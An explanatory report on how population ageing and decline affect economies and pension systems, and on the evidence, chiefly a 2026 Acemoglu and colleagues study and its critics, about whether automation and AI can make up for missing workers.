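# Automation, population decline and dependence on state transfers

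## What does an ageing, shrinking population do to an economy and its public budget?

A population ages when its share of old people rises, because people are living longer and having fewer children. Fewer births, sometimes combined with emigration, also cause populations to shrink. Most rich countries and many middle-income ones are ageing, and a growing number of them are also shrinking. This worries governments because people between about 20 and 65 do most of an economy's work, while much of public spending goes to people over 65.

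Automation is one possible remedy for a shrinking workforce, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have made it a more credible one. But automation may also change who earns the income that pays for pensions. In the extreme case, most households would live on payments from the state instead of wages.

### Ageing and shrinking are different problems

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population without migration keeps its size in the long run if this rate is about 2.1. South Korea's rate is about 0.7, so each new generation is roughly a third the size of its parents' generation.

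A small example separates the effects of size from those of age. Take a country of 100 people in which 50 work, and each worker produces 100 units of goods and services a year. Total output is 5,000 units and output per person is 50. Suppose the country shrinks to half its size with the same mix of ages. Total output halves to 2,500, but output per person is still 50. Now suppose the country keeps its 100 people while ten of the workers retire and nobody takes their place. Forty workers produce 4,000 units, and output per person drops to 40. The general rule is:

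output per person = output per worker × (workers ÷ population)

Ageing lowers the last term, but shrinking alone does not change it. Population size still matters because a public debt stays the same when there are fewer people to service it, and a railway or an army costs more per head in a small country than in a large one.

Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) projected the effect of ageing on output per person to 2060 in the *Employment Outlook*, an annual report of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. They assumed that output per worker would keep growing at its recent pace and that each group would enter and leave work at constant rates, so that only the make-up of the population changed. Growth in output per person slowed from 1.0% a year in the 2010s to 0.6%, leaving output per person 14% lower in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. It would still be almost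 a quarter higher than in 2024. Bassanini and colleagues add that even this is too optimistic a picture, because a rising share of output would go on health care and pensions just to maintain old people's living standards.

The projection depends heavily on the assumption that productivity is unaffected by demographic change. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, finding that lower birth rates were associated with faster growth in output per working-age adult over recent decades.

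### The projections

The standard forecasts come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition. The UN expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates an 80% chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% in its estimate ten years earlier. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and territories, which are home to 28% of the world's people.

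The world total combines very different national paths. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) lists the UN's population figures for four of the places below, and Population Clock's *Shrinking populations* gives Japan's. The right-hand columns show the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age (20 to 64). These ratios come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* and are also based on UN data.

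| | Population 2024 (millions) | Population 2100 (millions) | Change | Ratio 2024 | Ratio 2054 | Ratio 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,419 | 639 | −55% | 23 | 64 | 116 |
| South Korea | 52 | 22 | −57% | 29 | 85 | 122 |
| Japan | 124 | 77 | −38% | 55 | 80 | 82 |
| Western Europe (ratios: Germany / France) | 199 | 185 | −7% | 40 / 40 | 60 / 53 | 59 / 60 |
| United States | 345 | 421 | +22% | 31 | 43 | 53 |

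The United States ages while its population grows. Japan's population continues to fall between 2054 and 2084, but its ratio of old to working-age people hardly changes, because a constant low birth rate eventually produces a constant mix of ages. With 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, so the population keeps shrinking even after the mix of ages has settled. South Korea and China are far from that point, and both would have more people over 65 than people of working age by the 2080s.

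"Western Europe" in the table follows the UN's definition, which covers only Germany, France and their smaller neighbours. Italy, which the UN counts elsewhere, loses 40% of its people by 2100. The American increase depends on high immigration as well as longer lives, and Benzell and colleagues think the UN may well lower its migration figure because of current US policy.

Bassanini and colleagues put the dependency ratio for the OECD as a whole at 19% in 1980 and 31% in 2023, and project 52% in 2060. The OECD's pension publications give somewhat higher averages. *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025), for example, projects 52% in 2050. The difference apparently arises because those averages weight every country equally, whereas Bassanini and colleagues' 2060 figure weights countries by population.

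The population totals for 2100 are much less certain than the ratios for 2050. In countries whose populations have peaked, the UN assumes that fertility will recover slightly, to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, about a quarter of a child more than if current rates continued. It bases this on 39 countries where the rate fell below two and later rose again. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked instead at how many children each generation of women had over their lifetimes, and found no rebound where that number had fallen low. Both findings can be true, because when women postpone having children, the annual rate dips and then recovers even if they have no more children in total. If postponement explains much of the past recovery, the UN's long-range totals are too high.

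Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), estimate that humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026. The UN does not expect the global fertility rate to fall to 2.1 births per woman until the late 2040s. In their model, world population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

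This dispute matters less for pensions over the next few decades, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2060 is alive today. A baby boom would not help soon either, because children born now will not start work until the late 2040s. In the countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN expects the number of women of childbearing age to fall by a third by 2054, which limits how much a higher birth rate could help.

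### The arithmetic of a pay-as-you-go pension

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go: the contributions of people working now pay the pensions of people retired now. The money usually comes from a payroll tax, a tax on wages earmarked for social insurance. What such a scheme collects is the tax rate times the average wage times the number of workers. What it spends is the average pension times the number of pensioners. If the scheme balances, the two are equal, and dividing both sides by the total wage bill gives an identity:

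payroll tax rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

Suppose a country has 100 workers, sets the average pension at half the average wage, and funds pensions with a tax on wages. With 30 pensioners, the tax must be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15% of wages. With 60 pensioners, it must be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The average pension is the same in both cases, but workers keep 70% of their wages instead of 85%. If the government keeps the tax at 15%, the average pension has to fall to a quarter of the average wage. The government can also top up the scheme from other taxes, which shifts some of the cost to other people, or borrow, which delays it.

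If wages and pensions both double, the tax rate needed to fund pensions stays the same. How much economic growth helps therefore depends on indexation, the rule that determines whether pensions rise each year with wages or with prices.

The identity contains pensioners and workers, whereas the dependency ratio counts people by age, and policy can widen or narrow the gap between the two. Three variations on the country with 60 pensioners show how much room there is:

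- Employment. If only 75 of the 100 people of working age have jobs, there are 80 pensioners for every 100 workers and the tax is 40%.
- Retirement age. If ten of the 60 pensioners go on working, 110 workers support 50 pensioners and the tax is about 23%. A later retirement age acts on both sides of the ratio at once.
- Migration. If 20 working immigrants arrive, 120 workers support 60 pensioners and the tax is 25%, until the immigrants retire as well.

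South Korea already relies on longer careers. The OECD reports that 57% of Koreans aged 65 to 69 were in work in 2024, against an OECD average of 26%. Longer careers are plausible elsewhere too, since a 60-year-old in the OECD can expect to live another 23 years, about 17 of them in full health, according to Bassanini and colleagues. They also estimate that output per person would grow by 0.9% a year instead of 0.6% if countries got two thirds of the way to some very ambitious targets for migration and for the employment of women and older people. Of these measures, migration helps least in the long run, and the United Nations says it cannot offset ageing by itself.

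Benzell and colleagues simulated the world economy with pensions kept as generous as they are, fixing the benefit per retiree relative to income per person. In their simulation, the average payroll tax rises from 13.1% of covered earnings in 2017 to 25.4% in 2100, and reaches 38.1% in China, because the number of pensioners grows. The OECD's estimate is milder, but it covers richer countries and stops forty years earlier. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, expects yearly public spending on pensions and health to be higher by 3% of GDP in 2060, according to Accounting Times' *Late retirement increasingly likely as populations age, OECD warns*.

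Funded pensions, which pay out of assets saved in advance, avoid the identity but still face the underlying problem. People or machines have to produce the food and nursing care that retired people need at roughly the time they consume it. Pay-as-you-go pensioners have a claim on that output through the tax system, and funded pensioners have one through the assets they own. If fewer workers mean slower growth and lower returns, as the OECD warns they may, funded pensioners lose as well.

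### Where automation enters

Automation, the main kind of labour-saving technology, lets fewer workers produce the same output. The UN recommends automation and AI to countries whose populations have peaked. The OECD wrote in 2025 that AI can improve productivity but is no "silver bullet" for a lack of workers.

Automation could change how national income is divided between labour and capital. The labour share is what people receive for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. Benzell and colleagues put the American capital share at 34% in 2017, which leaves 66% for labour. At that split, an economy with an income of 100 would pay 66 in wages before it automates.

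Automation can raise output per worker, change who gets paid, or do both. Take an economy with an income of 100, of which 66 goes to wages. If machines make each worker more productive and pay rises in proportion, income might grow to 130 and wages to about 86, leaving the labour share at 66%. If the machines do the additional work themselves and their owners receive the whole gain, income still grows to 130 but wages stay at 66, or 51% of income. Machines could also replace workers while barely lowering costs, so that income stays near 100 and wages fall to, say, 50.

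An economy with an income of 130 can support its old people equally well however the gain is split. But a payroll tax applies only to wages, so where the labour share has fallen, the same tax rate raises no more than it did before the machines came.

### What "harmless" would mean

Optimists about automation sometimes say that it will make population decline harmless. The claim is really four claims, and each needs its own test.

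One test of how a shrinking population affects an economy is output per person, or whether the average person is at least as well off as with a stable population. Another is total output, or whether the economy as a whole keeps its size. A country can pass one test and fail the other. When Benzell and colleagues replaced the UN's 2017 population projections with those of 2024, China's share of world output in 2100 fell from 25.6% to 14.9%, although Chinese output per worker grew at the same rate in both runs. That may be tolerable for a Chinese household, but it is a serious loss for a government concerned about debt and military strength.

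The third test is solvent public services, meaning that the state can pay for pensions, health care and its other duties at the standard people expect without its debt outgrowing the economy indefinitely. The last is citizens' independence and political power. Wage earners can change employers or strike, and a government that relies on taxing their wages needs them to work. It is unclear what would replace that leverage if the state, or a few owners, held the machines and paid everyone else an allowance, however generous.

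Relying on state transfers, which are payments the state makes to people without buying work from them, is already normal in old age. Transfers supply 56% of the income of people over 65 on average, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*. The share is around 80% in Austria, Belgium, Finland, France and Luxembourg, and 13% in Mexico. Work provides another 27% on average, though some of that is the pay of younger relatives in the same household. This dependence doesn't generally mean poverty, since the average income of over-65s is 87% of the average for the whole population. But most of today's pensioners worked for decades before drawing a pension, and they live among people who still earn wages and pay the taxes. Advanced automation could make people of working age depend on transfers too.

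## Have ageing economies made up for missing workers with machines so far?

Birth rates have fallen across most of the world since the 1950s, but at different speeds, so economists can compare places that ran short of young workers with places that did not, and see which automated more and which grew faster. They have good evidence that ageing countries install more robots. They disagree about whether the machines made up for the missing workers, and much of the disagreement is about a study that Acemoglu and colleagues released in July 2026.

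### Why scarce workers can speed up automation

John Hicks proposed in 1932 that the scarcity and price of labour and other inputs steer innovation. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used this idea to explain why the United States adopted labour-saving machines faster than Britain in the nineteenth century. Robert Allen argued in 2009 that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high.

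Suppose a machine costs a factory 90 a year and does the work of two people. If each earns 40, the machine saves 80 in wages, so the factory does not buy it. If young workers become scarce and pay rises to 50, it saves 100 and the factory buys it. As more factories buy machines, engineers have more reason to design better ones.

Other technologies make workers more productive without replacing them, and a shortage of workers discourages companies from developing these. Suppose a tool costs a company 400 to develop and adds 5 to the output of each worker who uses it. With 100 workers the tool is worth 500, so the company develops it, but with 70 workers it is worth only 350, so the company drops the project.

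Daron Acemoglu's 2010 model covers both cases. In it, scarce labour encourages innovation if the new technology is strongly labour-saving, but discourages it if the technology is strongly labour-complementary, meaning that it makes an additional worker more valuable. Theory alone cannot determine which kind will dominate in an ageing country.

Fewer people also means fewer customers. The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that a business buys robots only if somebody will buy what the robots make. He cites an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, which found that faster population growth increased innovation in medicines.

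Even where scarcity does speed up automation, total output falls unless the response is large. If nothing else changes, losing 10% of workers cuts output by 10% times their share of national income. With a share of 0.6, the loss is 6%. Acemoglu and colleagues add the response of technology, which for small changes gives:

change in total output = labour share × (1 − R) × change in the number of young workers

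The numerator of the ratio R measures how quickly an additional worker loses value as automation advances. If machines make workers less valuable, losing workers makes machines more valuable, so a large numerator means that firms have a strong incentive to automate when workers are scarce. The denominator measures how quickly further automation loses value as firms do more of it, which weakens that incentive. If R is 0.5, machines make up half of the 6% loss. If R is 1, they make up all of it, and if R is 1.5, total output rises by 3%.

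In the model, losing workers can raise total output, even though firms could have installed the same machines earlier. Inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions, so they invest too little in them, and a shortage of workers pushes investment closer to the best level. The gains go mainly to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers. Automation lowers the value of the labour of young workers who compete with the machines.

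The standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, has no such response. When the workforce shrinks, the remaining workers share the existing machines, so output per worker rises for a while. Total output falls, and so does the capital stock, because a smaller workforce needs fewer machines. Both theories predict that output per worker will rise at first, so telling them apart requires looking at total output and capital.

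### Ageing and robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested the theory on industrial automation in *Demographics and Automation*. They argued that ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers who specialise in manual production tasks, the tasks that industrial robots take over. Countries that aged faster adopted more robots and other automation technology and produced more automation inventions. Within the United States, robotics-related activity was higher in commuting zones (local labour markets where most residents both live and work) that aged more.

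The data also fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's prediction that ageing would spur the most automation in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and in industries with more tasks that machines can do. In the industries most open to automation, productivity rose relative to other industries while the labour share fell, which weakens a payroll tax.

Michael Clemens and colleagues found in 2018 that American farms also mechanised more after the government stopped admitting Mexican labourers under the bracero programme in the 1960s.

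None of this shows that the machines made up for the lost workers. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) noted that ageing could raise or lower productivity once technology responds. A country might install many robots and still produce less than it would have with more young people.

### Birth rates and growth since 1950

In the 2026 study, Acemoglu and colleagues look at output directly. They measure births with the crude birth rate, the number of births each year per 100 people, because its records go back further than those of the total fertility rate. The world's crude birth rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, and South Korea's is now 0.46.

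A simple comparison of ageing with growth would mislead, because growth itself affects the age mix. Booming places attract young migrants, and rich ones keep old people alive for longer. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used births from twenty years before the start of the period they studied. Parents in 1950 could not have reacted to growth after 1970 unless they foresaw it, and the study assumes that they knew no more about future growth than the incomes and population of their time revealed. The main equation is:

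growth in GDP per working-age adult, 1970–2020 = constant + β × birth rate in 1950 + controls + error

"Working-age" means 20 to 70 in this study. The study controls for GDP per working-age adult in 1970, because poorer countries often catch up, and for the numbers of people aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70. It leaves out countries with fewer than a million people, four tax havens and three countries in crisis.

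The estimate of β is −0.268, with a standard error of 0.113. This means that a country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 27% higher GDP per working-age adult in 2020 than an otherwise similar country. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, excludes zero.

In the United States, Acemoglu and colleagues compared wages across 722 commuting zones, adjusting for workers' age, sex, race and education. A birth rate one point lower went with wages about 8% higher (coefficient −0.076, standard error 0.016). It makes sense that this figure is smaller than the one for countries, because local differences in birth rates fade faster than national ones. The workforce shrank less than half as much in a low-birth commuting zone as in a low-birth country.

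The timing also fits, because Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect before the smaller generation reached working age. GDP per working-age adult was then about 22% higher after twenty years and 29% higher after forty. This makes it less likely that low-birth countries were already growing faster. When they add birth rates from 1930 and 1940, however, growth differs even before the smaller generation starts work, which they think may be due to poor birth registration in those decades.

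The American birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below Mexico's. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, this difference alone accounts for 74% of the gap between the two countries' growth rates over the next fifty years, an effect they call "large but not implausible". That leaves only about a quarter of the gap for all other causes, which may seem too little to readers who know other reasons why Mexico grew more slowly.

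### Did total output hold up?

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that lower birth rates left total GDP broadly unchanged (coefficient −0.006, standard error 0.130). If they are right, machines fully made up for the missing workers.

The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be very different. Two standard errors either side of it gives a range from about −0.26 to +0.25, where a positive number means that lower birth rates reduced total GDP. Converted from logarithms, a birth rate one point lower would be consistent with total GDP in 2020 being anywhere from 22% smaller to 30% larger.

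According to the study, a birth rate one point lower leaves the working-age population about 22% smaller after seventy years. If technology and capital had not responded at all, this would cut total GDP by roughly 14%, assuming a labour share of 0.6. That loss is well inside the range, so the fifty-year comparison is consistent with machines having replaced all of the missing workers or none of them. Smith argues more generally that the study should say only that it could not find a negative effect on total GDP, not that there was none.

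A second, more precise estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues combines two 25-year periods, 1970–1995 and 1995–2020. It gives a coefficient of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.06. On this estimate, lower birth rates slightly raised total GDP. When they allow for different growth trends in different parts of the world, the coefficient becomes −0.07 with a standard error of 0.07, and the range for the effect on total GDP runs from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 23%. A large loss over 25 years therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

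### Was technology the reason?

The study uses several indirect measures to argue that machines have made up for missing workers. One is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that for total GDP to stay level thirty years after a smaller generation starts work, technology and capital must have added about 9.6% to output. They find that total factor productivity was about 15% higher by then, more than enough.

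But total factor productivity is a residual, so anything that made low-birth countries richer would raise it, including better government or more trade. Acemoglu and colleagues also tested whether productivity grew faster in American industries located in low-birth areas. The estimates were positive but too noisy to distinguish from zero. They also estimated that capital stocks rose in low-birth countries, contrary to the standard growth model, but this estimate is noisy too.

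Patents are closer to the machines themselves. The study uses patents that foreign inventors filed in the United States, so that all countries face the same patent office, and counts heavily cited patents for more. To identify automation patents, the researchers compared the text of each patent with official descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, and selected the tenth of patents that matched the most occupations. A birth rate one point lower went with these results about two decades after the smaller generation started work:

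- The share of patents in computing and communications was 10 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 4 points.
- The share from labour-intensive industries was 11 points higher, with a standard error of 7.
- The share of automation patents was 7 points higher, with a standard error of 9.

Only the result for computing is clearly different from zero, and computing patents are not all labour-saving. Automation patents match the theory most closely but give the weakest evidence, although they show a significant increase in the first decade. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that patents record where people invent machines, not where they use them, so a country could automate heavily with imported technology. The high-tech share of exports was also about 12 points higher in low-birth countries, and this estimate is precise.

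The researchers also tested three other reasons why low-birth countries might have grown faster. Women with fewer children might have taken more paid work, but women's employment was lower in countries with lower birth rates. Parents and schools might have invested more in each child, but across countries, lower birth rates went with slightly less schooling. In the United States, they went with a share of college graduates about 2 percentage points higher, which would raise average wages by about 1.5%, while the wage gain to be explained is more than 10%. Workers might also have left farms for factories sooner. There is some sign of this in the country data, but the effect is small or statistically insignificant, and the American data show the opposite. The weakness of these three explanations makes labour-saving technology a more plausible one but doesn't prove it.

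### Soldiers and civilians

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. Acemoglu and colleagues used civilian and military deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects. Civilian deaths occurred at all ages, so they mainly made a population smaller. Military deaths also made it older and left young workers scarce, because those killed were young men.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 31 countries. For each 1% of a country's 1935 population who died as soldiers, its GDP per person in 1985 was about 9% higher. For each 1% who died as civilians, it was about 4% lower, though this second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the 18 countries with data on age, military deaths reduced the share of young adults, but civilian deaths did not. The researchers infer that a shortage of young workers, rather than a smaller population as such, leads to automation.

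This comparison of 31 countries is suggestive at most, and it adjusts only for income in 1935. Germany and Japan lost many soldiers and then grew quickly, helped by American aid and open export markets. Poland lost many civilians and then spent the following decades under communist rule. These differences could produce the same pattern even if labour scarcity had no effect.

A comparison within one country avoids some of this problem. Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues reported in 2025 that French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labour-saving technology. This supports the link between labour scarcity and invention, but it doesn't show whether those regions maintained their output.

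### What the controls do to the result

Smith's main objection is that the cross-country result weakens as the researchers control for more differences between countries. The table gives the coefficient on the birth rate with additional controls, with standard errors in brackets. It covers the 107 countries with data on all the controls, which is why the first figure is −0.23 instead of −0.268. The American figures use birth rates from 1940 and wages from 1960 to 2020, a longer period than the one used to estimate the −0.076.

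| Additional controls | Countries: GDP per working-age adult | US commuting zones: wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 (0.11) | −0.15 (0.04) |
| Education | −0.17 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.03) |
| Urbanisation | −0.21 (0.11) | −0.15 (0.04) |
| Region | −0.17 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.03) |
| All together | −0.04 (0.12) | −0.07 (0.02) |

In the country column, the range includes zero once the education control is added, and the effect nearly disappears with all the controls. Smith argues that if measurable differences explain most of a result, unmeasurable ones may well explain the rest. He is surprised that the study doesn't control for the quality of a country's institutions, since Acemoglu won a Nobel prize for arguing that institutions determine which countries become rich.

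Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the estimate changes little when they add the controls one at a time. They say that with all of them at once, too little variation remains to identify an effect. That is fair, since the coefficient is then −0.04 with a standard error of 0.12, which is compatible with a substantial effect as well as with none. The fifty-year comparison therefore cannot separate birth rates from the other things that set these countries apart. The estimate from two 25-year periods holds up somewhat better, falling from −0.22 to −0.11 with all the controls, which Smith calls borderline.

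The result in the American column holds with the controls, and American cities share a national government and most of their laws, so differences in institutions are less of a concern. Smith objects instead that people move between cities. Talented workers left places like Gary, Indiana, for Boston and San Francisco after 1970, and the industries that wanted to hire them went to the same cities. If those cities happened to have low birth rates in 1940, wages there would have risen faster than elsewhere even without a labour shortage. Smith adds that a company can patent a robot in Boston and use it in Gary. Many of the commuting zones that use the most robots are old manufacturing centres such as Detroit.

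The study partly addresses this. It adjusts wages for education, although a degree captures only some of what makes a worker valuable. It also allows each commuting zone its own steady growth trend, and the coefficient is still −0.09 (standard error 0.02), but a steady trend would not capture sorting that sped up over time. The long-run coefficient shrinks from −0.15 to −0.05 when every commuting zone counts equally instead of being weighted by population. This favours Smith, because it means the effect is concentrated in large cities, where talent gathered.

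The country comparison is weaker on institutions, which differ widely between countries but are similar across American cities. The city comparison is weaker on migration, because many workers move between American cities and relatively few move between countries. Both comparisons still point the same way, which gives Acemoglu and colleagues some support, since a single alternative explanation could not easily explain both.

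### Output per what?

Smith also objects to how Acemoglu and colleagues measure success. Their "GDP per worker" is GDP per adult aged 20 to 70, including adults who don't work. Smith would prefer output per hour or per employed person to measure productivity, and GDP per person to measure living standards.

The choice between output per person and output per working-age adult matters because only the first counts old people. Suppose output per working-age adult grows by 10% while the share of the population that is of working age falls from 65% to 58%. Output per person then falls by about 2%. A paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao, as summarised by the Hoover Institution, finds that the two measures diverge as populations age. Japan is the best-known case, with respectable growth per working-age adult but poor growth per person.

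Between 1970 and 2020, countries with few births also had fewer children to support, so the two measures may not have differed much. They diverge when large older generations retire. The only relevant comparison in the 2026 study's appendix covers American commuting zones from 1980 to 2020. A birth rate one point lower was associated with wages about 11% higher and income per person about 5% higher, though the second figure just misses statistical significance. This suggests that about half of the wage gain reached the average resident, including children and pensioners.

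Smith also sees a contradiction with Acemoglu's other work. In 2017 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots lowered wages in the places that used them, whereas according to the 2026 study automation raised wages. Both results are possible in the model, because automation can hurt the workers it replaces while raising output and other workers' pay. But a higher average wage is then weak evidence of how young manual workers fared.

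### Two studies that found ageing harmful

Other researchers have found from similar data that ageing slows growth. Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023), in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, compared American states between 1980 and 2010. States with growing economies attract young people, so the researchers used the ageing predicted by each state's age structure ten years earlier instead of its actual ageing (NBER, *Population Aging and Economic Growth*).

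Maestas and colleagues found that a 10% increase in the share of people aged 60 and over reduced GDP per person by 5.5%. A third of this came from slower growth in employment and two thirds from slower growth in productivity. The theory of labour-saving technology predicts the opposite effect on productivity. Wages also fell. The researchers estimate that ageing cut American growth in GDP per person by 0.3 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2010.

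Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result and then tested two changes to the method. The first was to remove an adjustment that Maestas and colleagues had used to let states with different mixes of industries follow different paths in each decade. Without it, the estimated effect shrinks from −0.55 to −0.03. The second was to leave out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC. With only this change, the effect is −0.35 and no longer statistically significant. With both changes, it is slightly positive.

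This shows that the finding is fragile, not that it is wrong. Adjusting for industry makes sense because many older states also had declining factories or mines, but a sample of 48 states is too small to rule out the original estimate. The same adjustment also weakens the 2026 study's own result. When Acemoglu and colleagues added it to their two-period comparison of commuting zones, the wage coefficient shrank from −0.11 to −0.07, and to −0.03 with all their other controls, though it remained statistically significant in both cases. In those data, the ageing measure that Maestas and colleagues devised was associated with faster wage growth.

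Fumio Hayashi reached a gloomier conclusion in a 2025 paper on Japan's long stagnation. The paper covers 52 countries that had completed the demographic transition by 1990, meaning that people there already lived long and had few children. Among these countries, those with more people aged 50 to 79 for every person aged 20 to 49 had slower economic growth from 1990 to 2020. When Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the calculation, a 10% higher ratio was associated with annual growth about 0.35 percentage points lower. The relationship is weaker when the sample includes all countries. Smith takes this to mean that falling birth rates help countries at first and harm them once fertility is low.

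Acemoglu and colleagues object that Hayashi compares the level of ageing with the growth of income. When they compare the change in ageing with the change in income instead, the negative effect vanishes. The coefficient for the 52 countries goes from −3.7 to 0.4, with a standard error of 0.7. Which comparison is right depends on how ageing affects the economy, and that cannot be settled from the statistics alone. Hayashi argues that young people do much of the research that drives productivity. If so, a country should grow more slowly for as long as it has few young people, and the level of ageing is the right measure. If ageing only changes how much a country can produce at a given time, Acemoglu and colleagues are right to use changes.

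Hayashi's measure makes little difference to the 2026 result. When Acemoglu and colleagues add it to their equation and keep only countries that had completed the transition, the coefficient on the birth rate is −0.21, almost the same as for all countries.

### Very low birth rates

Suppose Acemoglu and colleagues are right about the past. Fernández-Villaverde doubts that their result says much about countries such as South Korea, because seventy years of data contain nothing like today's birth rates. In a comment that Smith quotes at length, he compares two fertility rates that most people would both call low:

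| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Population change per year | Population left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 76% | −0.9% | about 40% |
| 0.75 | 37% | −3.35% | about 3.5% |

If both populations start at the same size, the first is about eleven times as large as the second after a century. Fernández-Villaverde argues that the countries in the study are like the first row. Firms that lose 1% of their potential workers a year can make up for the loss as they replace worn-out machines with better ones. That doesn't show they could keep up with a loss three or four times as fast while demand for many of their products was also shrinking.

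Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) write in *Terra Incognita* that history usually holds lessons for today's economy, but none about population at current fertility rates. They acknowledge that AI could change the outlook. Fernández-Villaverde told Works in Progress that low fertility has good effects as well as bad ones, and that it is mainly a problem when the rate is very low, as in South Korea, China, Spain and Italy.

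Acemoglu and colleagues found some evidence that the effect does not fade as birth rates fall. It was at least as strong when they started from differences in birth rates in 1970 or 1980 as when they started from those in 1950. But few countries had very low fertility even in 1980.

The choice of equation also matters at low birth rates. The main version assumes that each one-point fall has the same effect, so a drop from 1.0 to 0.5 births per 100 people would raise GDP per working-age adult by about 12%. Another version, in the appendix, assumes that each halving has the same effect, so the same drop would raise it by about 42%, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The past data do not show which version is better, and the two give very different forecasts for East Asia.

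Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that changes as fast as those ahead, particularly in China, are "outside the support of the historical evidence", and that firms may respond differently in future. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary from the research centre that Acemoglu and Autor belong to, says China's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100. China leads the world in adopting robots, but it has done so while its workforce was still near its peak. The small generations now being born in China and South Korea will not reach working age until the 2040s, so no country has yet had to replace workers on that scale.

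## Can AI and robots do the jobs that ageing countries cannot fill?

In past decades, ageing countries installed robots mostly in factories. Many of the jobs they now struggle to fill are in nursing homes and hospitals or on farms and building sites, where machines may be much less useful.

National totals can hide this problem. Suppose a country has 100 workers in finance and 100 in elder care. Over ten years, 10 people retire from finance and 30 from care, and no young workers replace them. Meanwhile, machines become able to do the work of 40 people in finance and 10 in care. Finance then has 30 workers too many and care is 20 short, even though machines can do 50 jobs nationally and only 40 people have retired.

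### Old industries and young industries

*Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes a mismatch of this kind. AI and robots can most readily replace workers in industries with younger workforces, such as finance. They have less scope to do so in industries that employ many people and have older workforces, such as farming and health care. Rees still thinks they could offset the effects of an ageing workforce on the wider economy. Total output may therefore hold up because banks produce more with fewer people, even while hospital waiting lists get longer.

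There is less scope for automation, but still some. American farms mechanised when they lost their Mexican labourers, and farming in poorer countries could still gain a lot from ordinary machinery.

Industries can also run short of workers for different reasons. In American construction and mining, the share of workers aged 65 or over rose by 96.6% between 2011 and 2021, according to the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing's *Can we Expect AI to Make up for the Labour Force Shortages*. That was the largest increase of any occupational group, though probably from a low base. The smallest, 13.6%, was in personal care and service. Builders are therefore retiring or close to it, while care is likely to run short mainly because more old people will need looking after. A measure based only on the age of each industry's workers would miss the shortage in care.

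### Young workers and old workers

AI also affects age groups differently. André and Schief (2026), in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, measured exposure to AI using an OECD survey that tests adults' skills and asks about their work. Exposure includes both automation, where AI does a task instead of the worker, and augmentation, where it helps the worker do the task. Overall exposure is highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. Differences in education, occupation and country explain part of this pattern.

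Exposure to automation alone, however, is higher among young workers and falls quickly with age, because experience tends to make a worker more useful alongside AI. André and Schief therefore expect AI to compete mainly with young workers.

South Korean data support the same conclusion. *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank of Korea and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), sorts occupations by how far AI's abilities overlap with the skills they require, and by how well the nature of the job protects workers from replacement. About half of Korean jobs overlap heavily with AI: 24% of employment is in jobs where AI is likely to help the worker, such as many professional ones, and 27% is in jobs where it could replace the worker, such as clerical ones. Younger Koreans are more likely to work in both kinds of job, largely because they are better educated.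 The measures of exposure date from 2021 and 2023, and AI has become much more capable since, so they probably understate how much of this work it can do.

Hiring patterns fit these predictions so far. At companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). AI may not be the only cause, because companies that chose to adopt it may differ from others in many ways.

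In one respect, this suits an ageing country. It lacks young workers because fewer people were born, and a bank with fewer graduates to choose from can manage if it needs fewer of them. But the people who leave the workforce each year are experienced, and somebody has to replace them. A company that hires few juniors today may have nobody ready to take over from its senior staff in fifteen years, unless AI can do senior work by then.

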